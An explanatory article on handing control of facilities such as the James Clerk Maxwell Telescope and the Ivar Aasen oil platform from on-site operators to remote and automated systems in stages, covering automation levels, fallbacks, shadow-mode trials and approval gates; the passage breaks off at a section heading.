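# Handing control of physical facilities from on-site operators to remote and automated systems in stages

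## What is handed over when control leaves the site

Operators of telescopes, oil platforms, airport towers, power stations and chemical plants originally worked beside the equipment they controlled. Many owners have since moved part of that control to remote staff, automatic systems, or both. They have usually done so in stages, keeping the old arrangement available while they tried the new one, because a wrong command at such a site can release water or gas that cannot be recovered. The newest candidates for this work are AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools.

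Handing over control can mean moving the operator off the site or giving the operator's decisions to a machine. People often confuse the two because both leave fewer staff on site. An on-site operator controls the facility from inside its boundary. Remote operation means sending commands to the facility from outside that boundary. Automation is a device or program that carries out a task a person would otherwise do, a definition close to the one in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard for human factors. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* (Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory, distinguishes remote operation, which is meant to relocate people, from autonomous operation, which is meant to end the reliance on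 them for command and control.

A facility can adopt remote operation or automation without the other. For example, a clerk in an office 300 kilometres away might press every start and stop button, with nothing automated. A plant can also be highly automated but run on site, with a controller making every routine adjustment while a shift crew watches from the next room.

Control is remote when the operator is outside the site boundary, and distance from the equipment alone does not make it so. Operators in a nuclear plant's main control room work the reactor through cables from another part of the plant. The NRC's glossary uses the term "remote control" for this, but Hughes Green and colleagues count these operators as local. The boundary matters because an operator inside it can send a colleague to look at the equipment, and because commands from outside it have to travel over a link that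 may fail or that an intruder may reach.

### One pump, five jobs

At a site where a pump fills a storage tank, a gauge measures the water level and an alarm sounds when the tank is 90 per cent full. The operator's job there has five parts: sensing, diagnosing, deciding, acting and repairing. The owner can transfer each part separately.

The first task to leave the site is sensing, which the on-site operator does by hearing alarms and reading gauges. The owner can move this task off the site with telemetry, measurements that the equipment sends automatically to a distant operator. If that operator can see the data but cannot send commands, the arrangement is called remote monitoring, and someone on site still has to operate the controls. Telemetry carries only what sensors measure, so the distant operator won't hear a worn bearing or notice a puddle beside the tank unless the owner has installed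 a microphone or a camera.

The next step is to diagnose the alarm. The pump may have run too long, someone may have shut the outlet valve, or the gauge may be wrong. An engineer elsewhere can compare the level with the flow through the outlet and telephone the answer to the site. A program can make the same comparison.

Even when everybody agrees on the diagnosis, someone still has to decide what to do. The operator might stop the pump at once, or let it run because a large customer will start drawing water in ten minutes. An owner may well give the diagnosis to software and leave this decision to a person who knows the customer.

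Acting means stopping the motor. An on-site operator presses a button, a remote operator sends a command over a network, and a simple relay can stop the motor whenever the alarm sounds. The gauge, the relay, the controller and the network connecting them are part of the site's operational technology, which is the term for the computers and networks that control physical equipment. Once commands can arrive from outside the site, the owner also has to protect that technology against commands from unauthorized people.

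Repair is the hardest job to move. If the gauge has stuck, someone has to come with tools and free it. A site with no operators may therefore have mechanics on it every day, and readers learn little from a claim that a facility runs "unmanned" unless they know which of the five jobs its owner has moved.

### Four places for the control room

Hughes Green and colleagues describe four arrangements for a nuclear reactor that work equally well for other facilities. They developed the arrangements to prepare for licence applications. The arrangements are illustrations, and the NRC has not endorsed them.

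| Arrangement | Who sends the commands | What remains on site |
|---|---|---|
| A. Local control | Operators on site | The full control room and its staff |
| B. Local control with remote monitoring | Operators on site; outside staff see the data and may advise | The full control room and its staff |
| C. Remote control with a local control room | Operators outside the boundary | A full set of displays and controls, with staff available to take over |
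| D. Remote control without a local control room | Operators outside the boundary | A limited set of displays and controls, such as a shutdown panel; staff may come only when needed |

The line between B and C is less clear than it looks in the table. An engineer at the monitoring centre might recommend that the local crew test a valve, or a supervisor there might tell them to raise power. In the terms of the pump example, deciding has then moved off site, but the crew still does the acting and no electronic command crosses the site boundary. Hughes Green and colleagues suggest that whether such a case counts as B or C may depend on who is responsible for the decision and who directly handles the controls.

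Arrangement C depends on the transfer of control between its two rooms. Both crews need a reliable way to establish which of them has control, and small differences between their screens, in colours or equipment names, could mislead the crew taking over about the state of the plant. Large reactors commonly have a backup shutdown panel away from the main control room. In arrangement D, the control room is off the site, so the backup would be a panel beside the reactor. There may also be a continuum between C and D, depending on how many controls and people the owner leaves on site.

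An owner can also limit remote operators to a short list of permitted commands, or let them control everything except the safety equipment. *Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors* (2025) ranks remote operation by the level of access to reactor systems, so that physical and computer security requirements can be matched to each level.

In an early plan for full remote operation, several remote control rooms would take turns. In February 2000 the International Committee for Future Accelerators, a body of particle physicists, began studying whether laboratories around the world could run one large accelerator together. Czarapata, Hartill and colleagues (2001), in *Status Report of the Inter-Laboratory Task Force on Remote Operation*, proposed complete control centres at the site and at the major partner laboratories. Only one would be in charge at a time, and it would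 pass control on after a shift, or after weeks or months. Its operators would issue electronic permissions to anyone elsewhere who needed to work on the machine. The same group's shorter paper, *How to Commission, Operate and Maintain a Large Future Accelerator Complex*, proposed permissions fine enough to cover a single component and to limit what the holder could do to it. Fast control loops and time-critical machine protection would stay at the accelerator, wherever the operators were.

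Czarapata and colleagues estimated that an accelerator run remotely would still need a local staff of about 200. They expected failures to need an expert on site in about 1 per cent of cases, or at most 20 of an assumed 2,000 incidents a year. In a fire or flood, a formal procedure would transfer responsibility to a local crisis team. These numbers are extrapolated from existing machines, chiefly the HERA accelerator in Hamburg, which stood inside a large laboratory, so they are weaker evidence than a record of remote running would be. The group found no technical obstacle to the plan and expected the difficulties to come from management and communication.

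### The ladder of stages

None of these arrangements determines how much of the deciding a machine does. Engineers usually describe that with a scale of automation levels. The best-known early version is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The operators of these vehicles were already remote, so the open question was how much to leave to the computer. The scale had ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing the whole job. Practical versions are shorter. The NRC's guidelines for control-room interfaces have five levels: manual, shared, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous.

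For handing over a facility in stages, the usual rungs are these, with the pump as the example:

1. Monitor. The software displays the level and raises the alarm. A person does the rest.
2. Advise. The software recommends stopping the pump, and a person stops it or leaves it running.
3. Act after approval. The software prepares the stop command and sends it once a person agrees.
4. Act unless vetoed. The software shows that it will stop the pump in sixty seconds, and does so unless a person cancels.
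5. Act alone. The software stops the pump, and a person can read about it in the log.

The step from approval to veto is larger than it looks. If the operator is away from the desk, a system that needs approval does nothing, but one that allows time for a veto goes ahead. The same happens when the link to a remote operator fails, so moving the operator off the site changes the risk of a given level of automation even though its name stays the same.

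The rungs measure authority, the set of actions that an operator, human or machine, may take without asking anyone. A stage is a period in which authority is fixed, and it ends with a decision to widen, keep or withdraw that authority. A single rung can't describe a whole stage because authority differs from task to task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A pump controller can then rank high on acquiring information and low on choosing an action.

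Operating conditions matter as much. Hughes Green and colleagues give an example from shipping, where remote piloting was typical in open water while skilled crews on board did most of the work in the crowded waters near shore. The NRC has also looked at adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation. Owners commonly fix an operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the operator may run the facility, and reduce the authority outside it. For the pump, an owner might write down something like this:

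| Task for the software | Normal running | Gauge in doubt | Link to remote operator down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop the pump | Acts alone | Advises | May stop it, may not restart it |
| Start a second pump | Acts after approval | No authority | No authority |
| Change the alarm level | No authority | No authority | No authority |

No single level describes the whole table, and describing the pump as "level five" would be correct for only one cell.

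Researchers also disagree about how useful such scales are. Parasuraman and colleagues offered theirs as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber's defence of the idea, doubt its power to predict and question whether levels of automation help in designing and operating highly automated systems. Their doubt concerns predictions of how well people and machines will work together, which experiments must test. It matters less when an owner uses the levels as labels for permissions, which only requires everyone to agree on who may do what.

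### Safe states, fallbacks and gates

A permission should be judged by what happens when its holder makes a mistake. The first thing to establish is the facility's safe state, a condition it can stay in without harm if nobody acts. The pump that fills the tank is safe when stopped, at least until customers run short of water, but stopping a pump that keeps a mine dry is dangerous. Aircraft on their way to an airport can't stop in the air, so a control tower needs a more elaborate safe state than a tank does.

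Independent protection is a shutdown or limiting device that works whatever the operator or controller does. Here it could be a float switch above the alarm level that cuts power to the motor through its own wiring. This independence is easy to lose, for example if the switch takes its reading from the same gauge as the controller. A gauge stuck at 60 per cent would then make the controller, the alarm and the protection all fail. A wide overflow pipe to a pond would protect the tank without any device. Hughes Green and colleagues likewise count passive features of a reactor among the ways to reduce the need for human action.

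The fallback is the people, equipment and procedure that take control when the remote or automated operator fails. For the pump, that might be a technician on call, a stop button beside the motor and a page of instructions. Whether the fallback is enough depends partly on how quickly it can act. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, the pump delivers 200 an hour and nobody is drawing water. When the alarm sounds at 90 per cent, the tank has room for another 100 cubic metres, or thirty minutes of pumping. A technician who lives forty minutes away cannot prevent the overflow, so the float switch has to prevent it. Practice also matters, because people who rarely run the equipment may be slow when they have to take over.

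The owner should test the float switch during commissioning, when an installed system is tested and adjusted before the owner accepts it for normal use. The convincing test is to raise the water to the switch and see whether the motor stops, because sending a false signal from the controller tests the wiring but not the float.

The owner can test new decision-making software separately in shadow mode, running it on live data while the existing operator keeps control, and compare their decisions. The pump software might log "stop" at 85 per cent on a morning when the operator let the level climb to 88, and the engineers can then investigate the difference. The trial is inexpensive, and the software's mistakes cannot cause a flood. However, three quiet months may not include a single high-level alarm. Because the software's commands never reach the motor, the trial also does not show whether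 they would arrive or how the system would behave after a series of the software's own decisions.

A stage gate is the evidence and approval that the owner requires before the next stage begins. Before the pump's software moves from giving advice to acting after approval, the owner might require three months in shadow mode with at least ten high-level events, triggered deliberately if necessary. The owner might also require a written explanation of every disagreement, a float-switch test with real water, and the signature of someone who can refuse. The gate also has to allow a return to the previous stage. If the owner has already dismissed the technician and removed the stop button, withdrawing the software's authority leaves nobody to run the pump.

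## The James Clerk Maxwell Telescope: from staffed nights to remote operation

The James Clerk Maxwell Telescope (JCMT) is a 15-metre dish near the summit of Maunakea in Hawaii that observes radiation with wavelengths of around a millimetre or less. The site is about 4,300 metres up, where the air pressure is some 40 per cent lower than at the coast and people tire and think less clearly. For safety, the night operator always had a second person along, usually a visiting astronomer whose funding agency paid for the trip. Between 2013 and 2019, the observatory moved night-time control in stages to the town of Hilo, at sea level, mainly to save money.

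*Implementing Remote Observing at the JCMT* (Parsons, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest account of the change. Everyone who wrote it worked for the observatory, so they are assessing their own project.

A person kept making most of the decisions throughout, so this is a case of remote operation with some automation added. The summit control room stayed in place, as in remote control with a local control room (arrangement C), but nobody is there at night to take over.

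### Six years of stages

In August and September 2013 the staff built remote control for the roof, the doors and the drives that point the telescope. Commands went through the programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that already ran this machinery. The staff also installed cameras inside and outside the building, an infrared camera for clouds, and an automatic shutdown. They ran the first successful test in early October.

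Remote operation began with a trial in the mornings. A night shift lasted 12 or 13 hours, but a telescope of this kind can keep observing after sunrise until the sun warms the dish and unsettles the air. Nobody had been using those hours, so a failed trial would have taken very little observing time from the astronomers. From late October to December 2013, volunteers from the staff ran the telescope from Hilo on Monday to Thursday mornings. They observed only in favourable weather and while technicians and engineers were available at the summit to deal with faults.

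In January 2014 the observatory hired two part-time operators and extended the remote mornings to all seven days. The engineers normally worked at the summit from Monday to Thursday, so the remote operator probably had no such help nearby on the other three mornings. Between March 2015 and September 2019 the remote mornings added 22.8 productive hours a month, or about two nights' worth. In December 2014 the observatory also let the operators open the doors from Hilo to cool the telescope before the night's observing.

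The observatory first ran nights remotely because a key operator was pregnant. Doctors advise against working at the summit's altitude during pregnancy, and the observatory wanted to keep her at work. From 1 February 2016 she ran the telescope from Hilo on her shifts, about a third of all nights, while her colleagues continued to work at the summit. Full summit operation resumed in September 2016, which was easy because the observatory had kept its summit crew and procedures for the other nights.

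The last checkpoint was a review in September 2019. The staff examined all the hardware, software and safety arrangements that the change would affect, and everyone at the observatory could contribute. They considered three risks: damage to the unattended building, longer instrument breakdowns and poorer data. By then almost all the necessary equipment had been in use for years. Full remote operation began on 1 November 2019.

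That gate had weaknesses. The review was internal, and the observatory had already set the date for the switch. The staff also knew that the roof and doors might fail to close in bad weather and needed an extensive electrical and pneumatic overhaul. A stricter gate would have required this work to be finished before the switch. Instead, the work ran from October 2019 to October 2020, and the telescope operated remotely for most of a year before its most important protective equipment was fully repaired.

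### When the link fails

The automatic shutdown of 2013 deals with the case in which the operator in Hilo can no longer reach the telescope. It works like this:

1. While a remote operator is on duty, the operator's software and the telescope control system keep up a regular exchange of signals. The staff call it the dead man handshake, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.
2. If the exchange stops, the control system treats the operator as absent, whether the cause is a broken cable or a crashed computer.
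3. The closing procedure then starts at the summit, with no command from Hilo.
4. The roof and doors close, which puts the telescope in its safe state.

The decision to close the roof has to be made at the summit, because a command from Hilo could not arrive while the link is down. It makes sense to close without first looking for the cause, since a false alarm wastes some observing time but an open roof in freezing fog could destroy the telescope.

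*Remote Operations and Nightly Automation of The Red Buttes Observatory* (Kasper, Ellis and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for a similar system on a much smaller telescope in Wyoming. In automated running, a program reads weather data from a website. If it cannot reach any source, or if the data are more than ten minutes old, it treats the network as down and closes the dome until the connection returns. Rain can arrive in less than ten minutes, so a wetness sensor also triggers closure through a direct electrical connection. The emergency shutdown takes about five minutes, and the backup battery lasts fifteen.

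Such a system still depends on working motors and doors, which is why the unfinished overhaul at the JCMT mattered. A software handshake may also fail to detect that the operator has fallen asleep, because if the computer in Hilo replies automatically, the exchange shows only that the link is up.

### The work the operator did by hand

The JCMT's instruments could be operated remotely long before 2019, and none of them needed anyone to top up liquid coolant at night. The hands-on work left for the operator was mostly dealing with problems in the cooling machinery. Compressors keep the instruments at about four degrees above absolute zero, and water chillers keep the compressors from overheating. Short power failures are very common at the summit, and the observatory has no backup supply large enough for this equipment. After each failure, the chillers restart automatically, one after another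 to avoid overloading the circuits, and each then starts its compressor.

Occasionally a chiller does not restart, or a compressor motor runs without producing any cooling. The operator used to walk over and switch the unit off and on again. For SCUBA-2, the telescope's most sensitive camera, operators now do this with remote power switches, which they used successfully during the first year. However, the switches do not show what is wrong. Parsons and colleagues write that operators ideally need to know a unit's fault state before deciding to restart it, and engineers were still working on those readings a year after the change. The switches can also fail, which is a new risk.

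Some of this manual work had no remote replacement. When a chiller broke down or leaked, the operator could swap in a spare, often without interrupting use of the instrument. HARP, another instrument, sometimes needs someone to open a small valve while it cools down again. As of late 2020, the staff had not changed HARP's cooling system but were considering adding a motor to the valve.

Helium recovery was a more delicate job. SCUBA-2's detectors operate at less than a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, in a refrigerator that circulates a mixture of two forms of helium. If the camera warms up unexpectedly, automatic equipment recovers the gas, but the operator often fixed small faults before it had to act. After a serious fault, the operator helped to recover the mixture by hand and separate the two forms, so that the camera could be cooled again sooner.

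Remote operators received an on-screen copy of the gas system's control panel, which lets them stop and start the refrigerator and recover the mixture. The physical panel also had a reset button that stopped every pump and closed the valves, so the camera could safely warm up unattended. The staff were working on a version of the screen that at first shows only this button, the one control that is safe to use when in doubt, and hides the others until someone enables them.

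An operator at the summit could step outside to judge the weather. The operator in Hilo uses cameras, including infrared ones that show fog approaching the summit ridge early enough to close the roof. Operators of the various Maunakea telescopes also share what they see in a chat channel. Parsons and colleagues point out that these reports may disappear, because each telescope that goes remote leaves fewer people on the mountain.

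After a snowfall, someone has to inspect the building on site before it opens, which the remote operators could not do from a distance. In the first year, the operator twice travelled to the summit for this inspection. Day engineers, the mountain's rangers and staff at other telescopes also provided useful information.

The visiting astronomer's second job was to check the data as they came in, but software had made most of that work unnecessary. Yet in *Setting the standard* (2014), Dempsey, Bell and colleagues on the telescope's staff had argued that keeping some observers involved was vital to scientific productivity and to the life of the facility. Three of them also co-wrote the later paper, which still maintains that astronomers who have visited write better proposals, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. The observatory planned to invite early-career astronomers to Hilo for a few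 weeks at a time.

### Tighter limits

When the staff left, the observatory lowered the humidity and wind speed at which the telescope has to close, because it is harder to judge the weather through a camera than in person outdoors. The humidity limit reduced observing time by roughly six hours in the first year, about half of one productive night. The wind limit shortened observing on eight nights. The staff intended to review both limits, and perhaps relax them, after improving the weather station.

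At Red Buttes, Kasper and colleagues set a wider safety margin for times when the weather data are less reliable. Their program normally closes the dome when the wind reaches 40 kilometres an hour or humidity reaches 80 per cent. If the observatory's own weather station stops reporting, the telescope can keep working with data from the regional airport, but the program makes the limits 10 per cent stricter, which would mean 36 kilometres an hour and 72 per cent.

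### Results of the first year

Before the change, staff were at the JCMT for about 70 per cent of the hours in a week. Afterwards they were there for about 20 per cent, roughly the engineers' four working days. At other times, support staff were two hours away by road.

Parsons and colleagues compared four months of summit operation with five months of remote operation. The fault rate is a percentage of observing time.

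| Average | March–June 2019, nights run from the summit | June–October 2020, nights run from Hilo |
|---|---|---|
| Productive hours per night | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Science hours per night | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Calibration hours per night | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Engineering and commissioning hours per night | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fault rate at night | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Productive hours per morning | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Fault rate in the morning | 4.8% | 8.7% |
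| Overall fault rate | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The night-time fault rate hardly changed, which is the best evidence that the move did no harm. Productive time rose by about the hour that the crew used to spend travelling between the telescope and their lodgings lower on the mountain. Science hours per night still fell, because the staff were commissioning a new instrument, which took more than the time gained.

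Parsons and colleagues describe the fault rate as consistently at or below 3 per cent, which is slightly better than their table shows. They do not discuss the mornings, when the rate nearly doubled. Distance alone cannot explain the increase, because the morning operator was already working from Hilo in 2019. Perhaps it mattered that in 2019 a summit crew had just finished its shift, whereas in 2020 nobody had been in the building overnight. Each morning had only about two observing hours, so a few bad days could also have produced the difference.

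The choice of months also weakens the comparison, because it sets spring against summer and autumn and leaves out the first winter of remote operation. That winter was extremely wet and must have been the hardest test of the new weather arrangements. COVID-19 restrictions then stopped observing from March to May 2020, so the first year included less than ten months of operation. No operator had to go to the summit to fix a fault in that time, which is a good result, but rare failures may not occur in such a short period.

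The pandemic also had an unplanned benefit. The JCMT was observing again within two days of the state lifting its restrictions, and a second control room in Hilo kept the night and morning operators apart.

### How other Maunakea telescopes made the change

The JCMT's staff had learned from a neighbouring telescope, the United Kingdom Infrared Telescope (UKIRT). The Joint Astronomy Centre, which then ran both, switched UKIRT to remote operation in December 2010, less than a year after the need became apparent. According to *Switching the United Kingdom Infrared Telescope to remote operations* (Kerr, 2011), the switch was meant to cut UKIRT's yearly cost to its British funder from $3.7 million to $2 million, so that running it would look better than closing it.

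UKIRT could switch quickly because the JCMT still had a crew at the summit every night. According to the Institute for Astronomy's *Remote Operations Implemented for UKIRT* (2010), someone had to be present when UKIRT's dome opened to check that the public was at a safe distance and that there was no ice, snow or obstruction. The JCMT crew did this on their way to work, and if they left the mountain, UKIRT had to close. Kerr's fault rate of about 2 per cent, after a couple of months, is therefore for a telescope that still relied on the JCMT's on-site staff. UKIRT later passed to the University of Hawaiʻi, which announced in July 2026 that science operations would end that September. Maui Now's *UH continues decommissioning of UKIRT telescope; science operations to end this fall* (2026) attributes the decision to ageing facilities, funding and the university's obligations on the mountain.

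The Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope (CFHT) took longer and prepared more systematically. In *Retrofitting the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope for remote operations*, Gajadhar, Vermeulen and Cruise describe a project that began in 2007 with a list of every technical problem in the previous 18 months that had needed someone at the summit. For each problem, the team decided whether to remove the risk, reduce it, accept it or pass it to another group. They then converted the observatory one system at a time, using each new system in nightly work before converting the next. One person operated the dome shutter from the summit control room while another stood beside it and watched. In the final period, the observer sat at the summit but ran everything as if from the headquarters in Waimea. Routine remote operation began in February 2011.

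CFHT's rules for taking back control give priority to the people on site. Only one control room can have full control at a time. Staff at the summit can take over completely, but Waimea cannot start remote observing unless the summit crew has left the system in standby. If they forget, someone has to intervene by hand. The designers accepted this inconvenience to protect people working near the machinery. The dome closes automatically for high humidity, rain, strong wind or a lost link, and the remote observer can delay the closing only briefly and under specific conditions.

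Gemini North rehearsed remote operation in a similar way in 2015. According to Gemini Observatory's *Base Facility Operations*, night staff first worked in the summit control room without going to the telescope floor to fix faults or outside to check the weather. When they moved to Hilo, day crews stayed into the evening to help set up. A couple of employees also remained at the telescope each night as a "safety net", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Staff of Gemini telescope begins remote operations* (2015). Gemini North completed the transition by January 2016.

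Gemini's fallback depended on the road, and a two-hour drive is a reliable estimate of the response time only while the road is open. In July 2019, activists were controlling access to the mountain, and technicians could not get through to deal with a critical fault in the cooling system. Gemini Observatory reported that two of them were allowed up less than 24 hours later, during a single night. According to Big Island Now, they shut off the compressors and began to warm up two instruments that were at risk, finishing just after two in the morning.

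The Keck Observatory, which has two large telescopes on the mountain, has moved most cautiously. Gajadhar, Jordan and Stomski (2018), in *Understanding the risk of unattended nighttime operations at W. M. Keck Observatory*, searched the night fault reports from 2010 to 2016 for problems that had required someone at the summit. The first phase was due to start on 21 February 2024, with operators at the summit working as if they were remote, according to Keck Observatory's *2024-02-15 Meeting notes* (2024). Under the plan in Keck Observatory's *2023-10-26 Meeting notes* (2023), the operator would check the dome by camera and then send a colleague in to compare results. This tests the cameras directly, which a night of remote running without faults would not do. The guideline for faults was to try remote methods for 15 minutes before using the old ones.

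Keck's later gates are stricter than the JCMT's. Keck Observatory's *2025-03-13 Meeting notes* (2025) describe a second phase that would begin after an internal review and the introduction of automatic protection for the building, and would last at least six months. The third phase, with nobody at the summit, would first require an external review. Keck Observatory's *2025-06-05 Meeting notes* (2025) report that the readiness review for the second phase did not end in approval because the test plan for the automatic protection was unfinished.

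The problems described in Keck Observatory's *2025-07-17 Meeting notes* (2025) suggest the caution was justified. A telephone company had retired its service for converting emails into text messages, so some instrument alarms no longer reached staff who were its customers. On one telescope, two of the four shutter motors seemed to have been running at different speeds, a fault that only the other telescope had the sensors to detect. The staff had also not followed the emergency plan during a power failure of a kind that it covered.

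## The Ivar Aasen oil platform: moving the control room ashore

Ivar Aasen is an oil and gas field in the Norwegian North Sea, about 175 kilometres from the coast. In January 2019 its operator, Aker BP, began running the platform from an office in Trondheim, becoming the first company on the Norwegian continental shelf to run a staffed platform from land. The platform kept its own control room, so it is an example of arrangement C, remote control with a local control room.

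The telescope buildings on Maunakea were mostly empty at night, so a remote operator's mistake there would mainly have damaged equipment. On an oil platform, people live beside the plant. *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*, a November 2018 Reuters report in Offshore Engineer, said Ivar Aasen had about 70 people aboard, including four control-room operators.

### What the control room does

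Control-room operators watch pressures, flows and levels, respond to alarms, and start and stop equipment. They also coordinate much of the other work on board. According to Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*, they help activate work permits and manage the arrival of vessels and helicopters within 500 metres of the platform.

A work permit is written permission for a particular job, such as welding near a gas pipe or opening a pump for repair. Before activating one, the operator must know that the equipment is shut down and will stay shut down until the work is finished. A ship or helicopter near the platform is also a hazard, and the operator needs to know about it before starting anything that might release gas. In an emergency, the control room can shut down the plant and must help the people on board find out what is happening.

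These tasks depend on people sharing information. In 2011 the research institute SINTEF examined BP's earlier plan to move control of wells on Norway's Valhall field ashore. Its report, Johnsen, Antonsen and Korsvold's *Verifikasjon i forbindelse med samtykke til oppstart av Valhall kontrollrom land* (2011), discusses the 1988 fire on the British platform Piper Alpha, where the problems included a poor handover between shifts and a flood of alarms in the control room, while neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire.

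### From the development plan to the switch

The Ivar Aasen development plan, which the Norwegian authorities approved in 2013, called for a control room on land that could control the field, according to Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator (then called the Petroleum Safety Authority). The project therefore included two identical control rooms, one on the platform and one in Trondheim, so Aker BP did not have to convert an old platform.

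Production started on 24 December 2016, according to Offshore Energy's *Aker BP gains consent to move Ivar Aasen control room onshore*. Aker BP controlled the field from the platform's control room for the first two years. By the time it moved control ashore, it had operators who knew the plant from working beside it.

The regulator inspected the arrangements on 21 August 2018. Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløysinga for Ivar Aasen* (2018), the audit report, describes how Aker BP planned to make the change:

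1. Operators from the platform's control room would move to Trondheim and run the field in 12-hour day shifts, while extra staff took their places offshore. At night the platform would take control back and the Trondheim room would be empty.
2. After every shift crew had taken part, Trondheim would keep control day and night.
3. Newly hired operators would start work in Trondheim as they came to know the platform. When their training ended, probably in the third quarter of 2019, the room would change to 8-hour shifts on weekdays and 12-hour shifts at weekends.

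In the first step, the same operators worked from a new room, so an operator who noticed something odd could more easily tell whether the room was the cause. Control also moved ashore and back each day, so the crews would practise returning it offshore every evening. The requirement for ending this step was weaker, because it was based on the number of crews, and the audit report mentions no minimum number of faults, drills or broken links. A run of quiet weeks could have satisfied it.

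World Oil's *Aker BP operates Ivar Aasen from Trondheim, onshore* (2019) carried the company's announcement of the switch on 16 January 2019. Two months earlier, Aker BP had told Reuters it expected to complete the change in the second quarter of 2019. So the January date probably marks the start of the day shifts in Trondheim, with full-time control following some months later.

### What the regulator criticised

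Havtil divides its findings into non-conformities, which are breaches it has established, and improvement points, where it suspects a breach but lacks the information to prove one. The Ivar Aasen audit produced one non-conformity and four improvement points.

The non-conformity concerned the emergency shutdown system, which relies partly on programmable controllers. Norwegian rules require another way to bring the platform to a safe state if those controllers fail, and operators in the central control room must be able to use it. Only the control room on the platform had this function, and Aker BP had no plans to install it in Trondheim. Once Trondheim became the central control room, operators there would have had to ask someone on board to shut down the plant if the controllers failed.

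Aker BP applied for consent on 7 September and told the regulator on 15 October that it would install and test the missing function before using the onshore room permanently. The regulator consented on 5 November, and its letter, Havtil's *Samtykke til bruk av kontrollrom på land for Ivar Aasen* (2018), makes this a condition. The word "permanently" seems to have allowed the day-shift trial to begin first, which would have been reasonable because the platform's control room had the function all along.

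This approval step was stricter than the internal review at the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope, because an outside regulator could refuse, and the regulator found a fault that the company's plans had left in place. But it accepted a promise to fix the fault, and its letter did not require a second inspection before the switch.

It attaches no conditions to the improvement points either, although one of them concerned communication, which is central to remote work. Aker BP's project team had mapped how control-room operators communicate, and at the audit meeting the company said that 40 to 50 per cent of this communication was face to face. The project report omitted that figure, along with informal conversation and contact with the drilling contractor. Moving the operators ashore would remove most of that face-to-face contact with the platform, so the people approving the move needed to know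 how much there was.

The regulator also objected that the project report did not explain why the project would miss one of its goals. The project's mandate required control from land to be as safe as before and to improve health, safety and the environment on the platform. The report concluded that control from land would be as safe if the company dealt with the identified risks, but found nothing that would improve health, safety and the environment in the short term.

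The emergency plan also assumed that a rescue helicopter could work in all light and weather conditions, which the regulator considered oversimplified. The fourth point concerned the security analysis, and the regulator kept the details secret. Aker BP had until 26 October to reply to all the findings (Havtil, 2018).

### Who can take control back

Under the plan in the audit report, the people who used to run the control room stayed on the platform as field operators, who work among the equipment. They were also to take occasional turns in the Trondheim control room to keep up their skills, and to take over in the platform's control room if communication with land failed.

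The new operators in Trondheim would train offshore on the normal rota and then spend three or four separate weeks a year on the platform. Both groups would then know the plant and their colleagues at the other site, which should help when a field operator reports a strange noise and someone ashore has to decide whether it matters.

The audit report does not explain how one room releases control and the other accepts it, or whether the plant shuts down automatically when the link fails. Automatic shutdown matters because a field operator may be some way from the onboard control room when the platform loses contact with Trondheim, and the platform depends on its automatic protection until that person reaches the desk. The identical control room on board shortens the interruption only if someone qualified can get to it quickly.

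Aker BP's project report also warned that having different shifts on land and offshore would make it harder to form one team and would increase the number of handovers. With 8-hour shifts, the Trondheim room changes crews three times a day instead of twice. At Valhall in 2011, Johnsen and colleagues had advised BP to consider matching the shifts more closely and to practise handovers, using a single electronic log that would still be useful if the communication lines failed.

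Their report also called for indicators to monitor safety after the move, including regular measurements of the link's quality and stability. These measurements could reveal a deteriorating connection before it failed. Because accidents are rare on any platform, the measurements would also give an owner better evidence for continuing remote operation than an absence of accidents would.

### Gains, objections and replies

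On the day of the switch, Aker BP claimed the move had "considerable potential for increased revenues" because reservoir specialists and control room operators would work closer together and understand each other better. It also expected new digital tools to cut costs over time. The company said the rest of the offshore staffing would stay the same.

The Valhall report gives some support to the first claim. Johnsen and colleagues wrote that companies that connected their offshore and onshore staff more closely seemed to gain from better planning, maintenance and production. They seemed to gain little from moving jobs ashore, and the change tended to create jobs on land without cutting many offshore.

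Staff numbers at Ivar Aasen do not show a clear saving. In October 2020 the platform had about 50 people on board on average, and about 14 people operated it from land, according to Offshore Engineer's *Losing Control?*, another Reuters report. The control room had only four operators on board, so moving it ashore cannot explain the whole fall from 70. The 14 people ashore presumably cover all the shifts, so they cannot be compared directly with those four. The company does save on helicopter transport and offshore pay, which the leader of the SAFE union, Hilde-Marit Rysst, said could account for nearly half of a worker's total salary.

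Rysst also argued that people who "sit on the bomb" react differently from people far away. Audun Ingvartsen, leader of another union, Lederne, said its members still wondered whether onshore control was safe enough. Lederne had just ended a strike that shut six fields. Ingvartsen said the strike was not against moving controls ashore, and that the union wanted to take part in the safety discussions and to have an agreement covering its members in onshore control rooms.

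An operator ashore has less information about the platform. Johnsen and colleagues write that before the move at Valhall, the operator could sense smells, vibration, temperature and sound directly, and had colleagues in the same place. After the move, the operator would have sound and pictures sent over a network. But an operator ashore is in no danger from a fire on the platform and can keep working through it as long as the network link stays up.

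Aker BP and Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, replied that they were moving controls gradually and that workers on the platforms could take over if necessary. The regulator told Reuters there had been no incidents related to remote control and it had found no reason to object to the technology. A representative of a third union, Industri Energi, said there was no sign that workers at Ivar Aasen felt unsafe, though he was concerned about jobs and about fully automated platforms later on. However, the regulator was describing the record so far, and less than two years of operation at one staffed platform was little evidence about the risk of major accidents.

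### Valemon and Martin Linge

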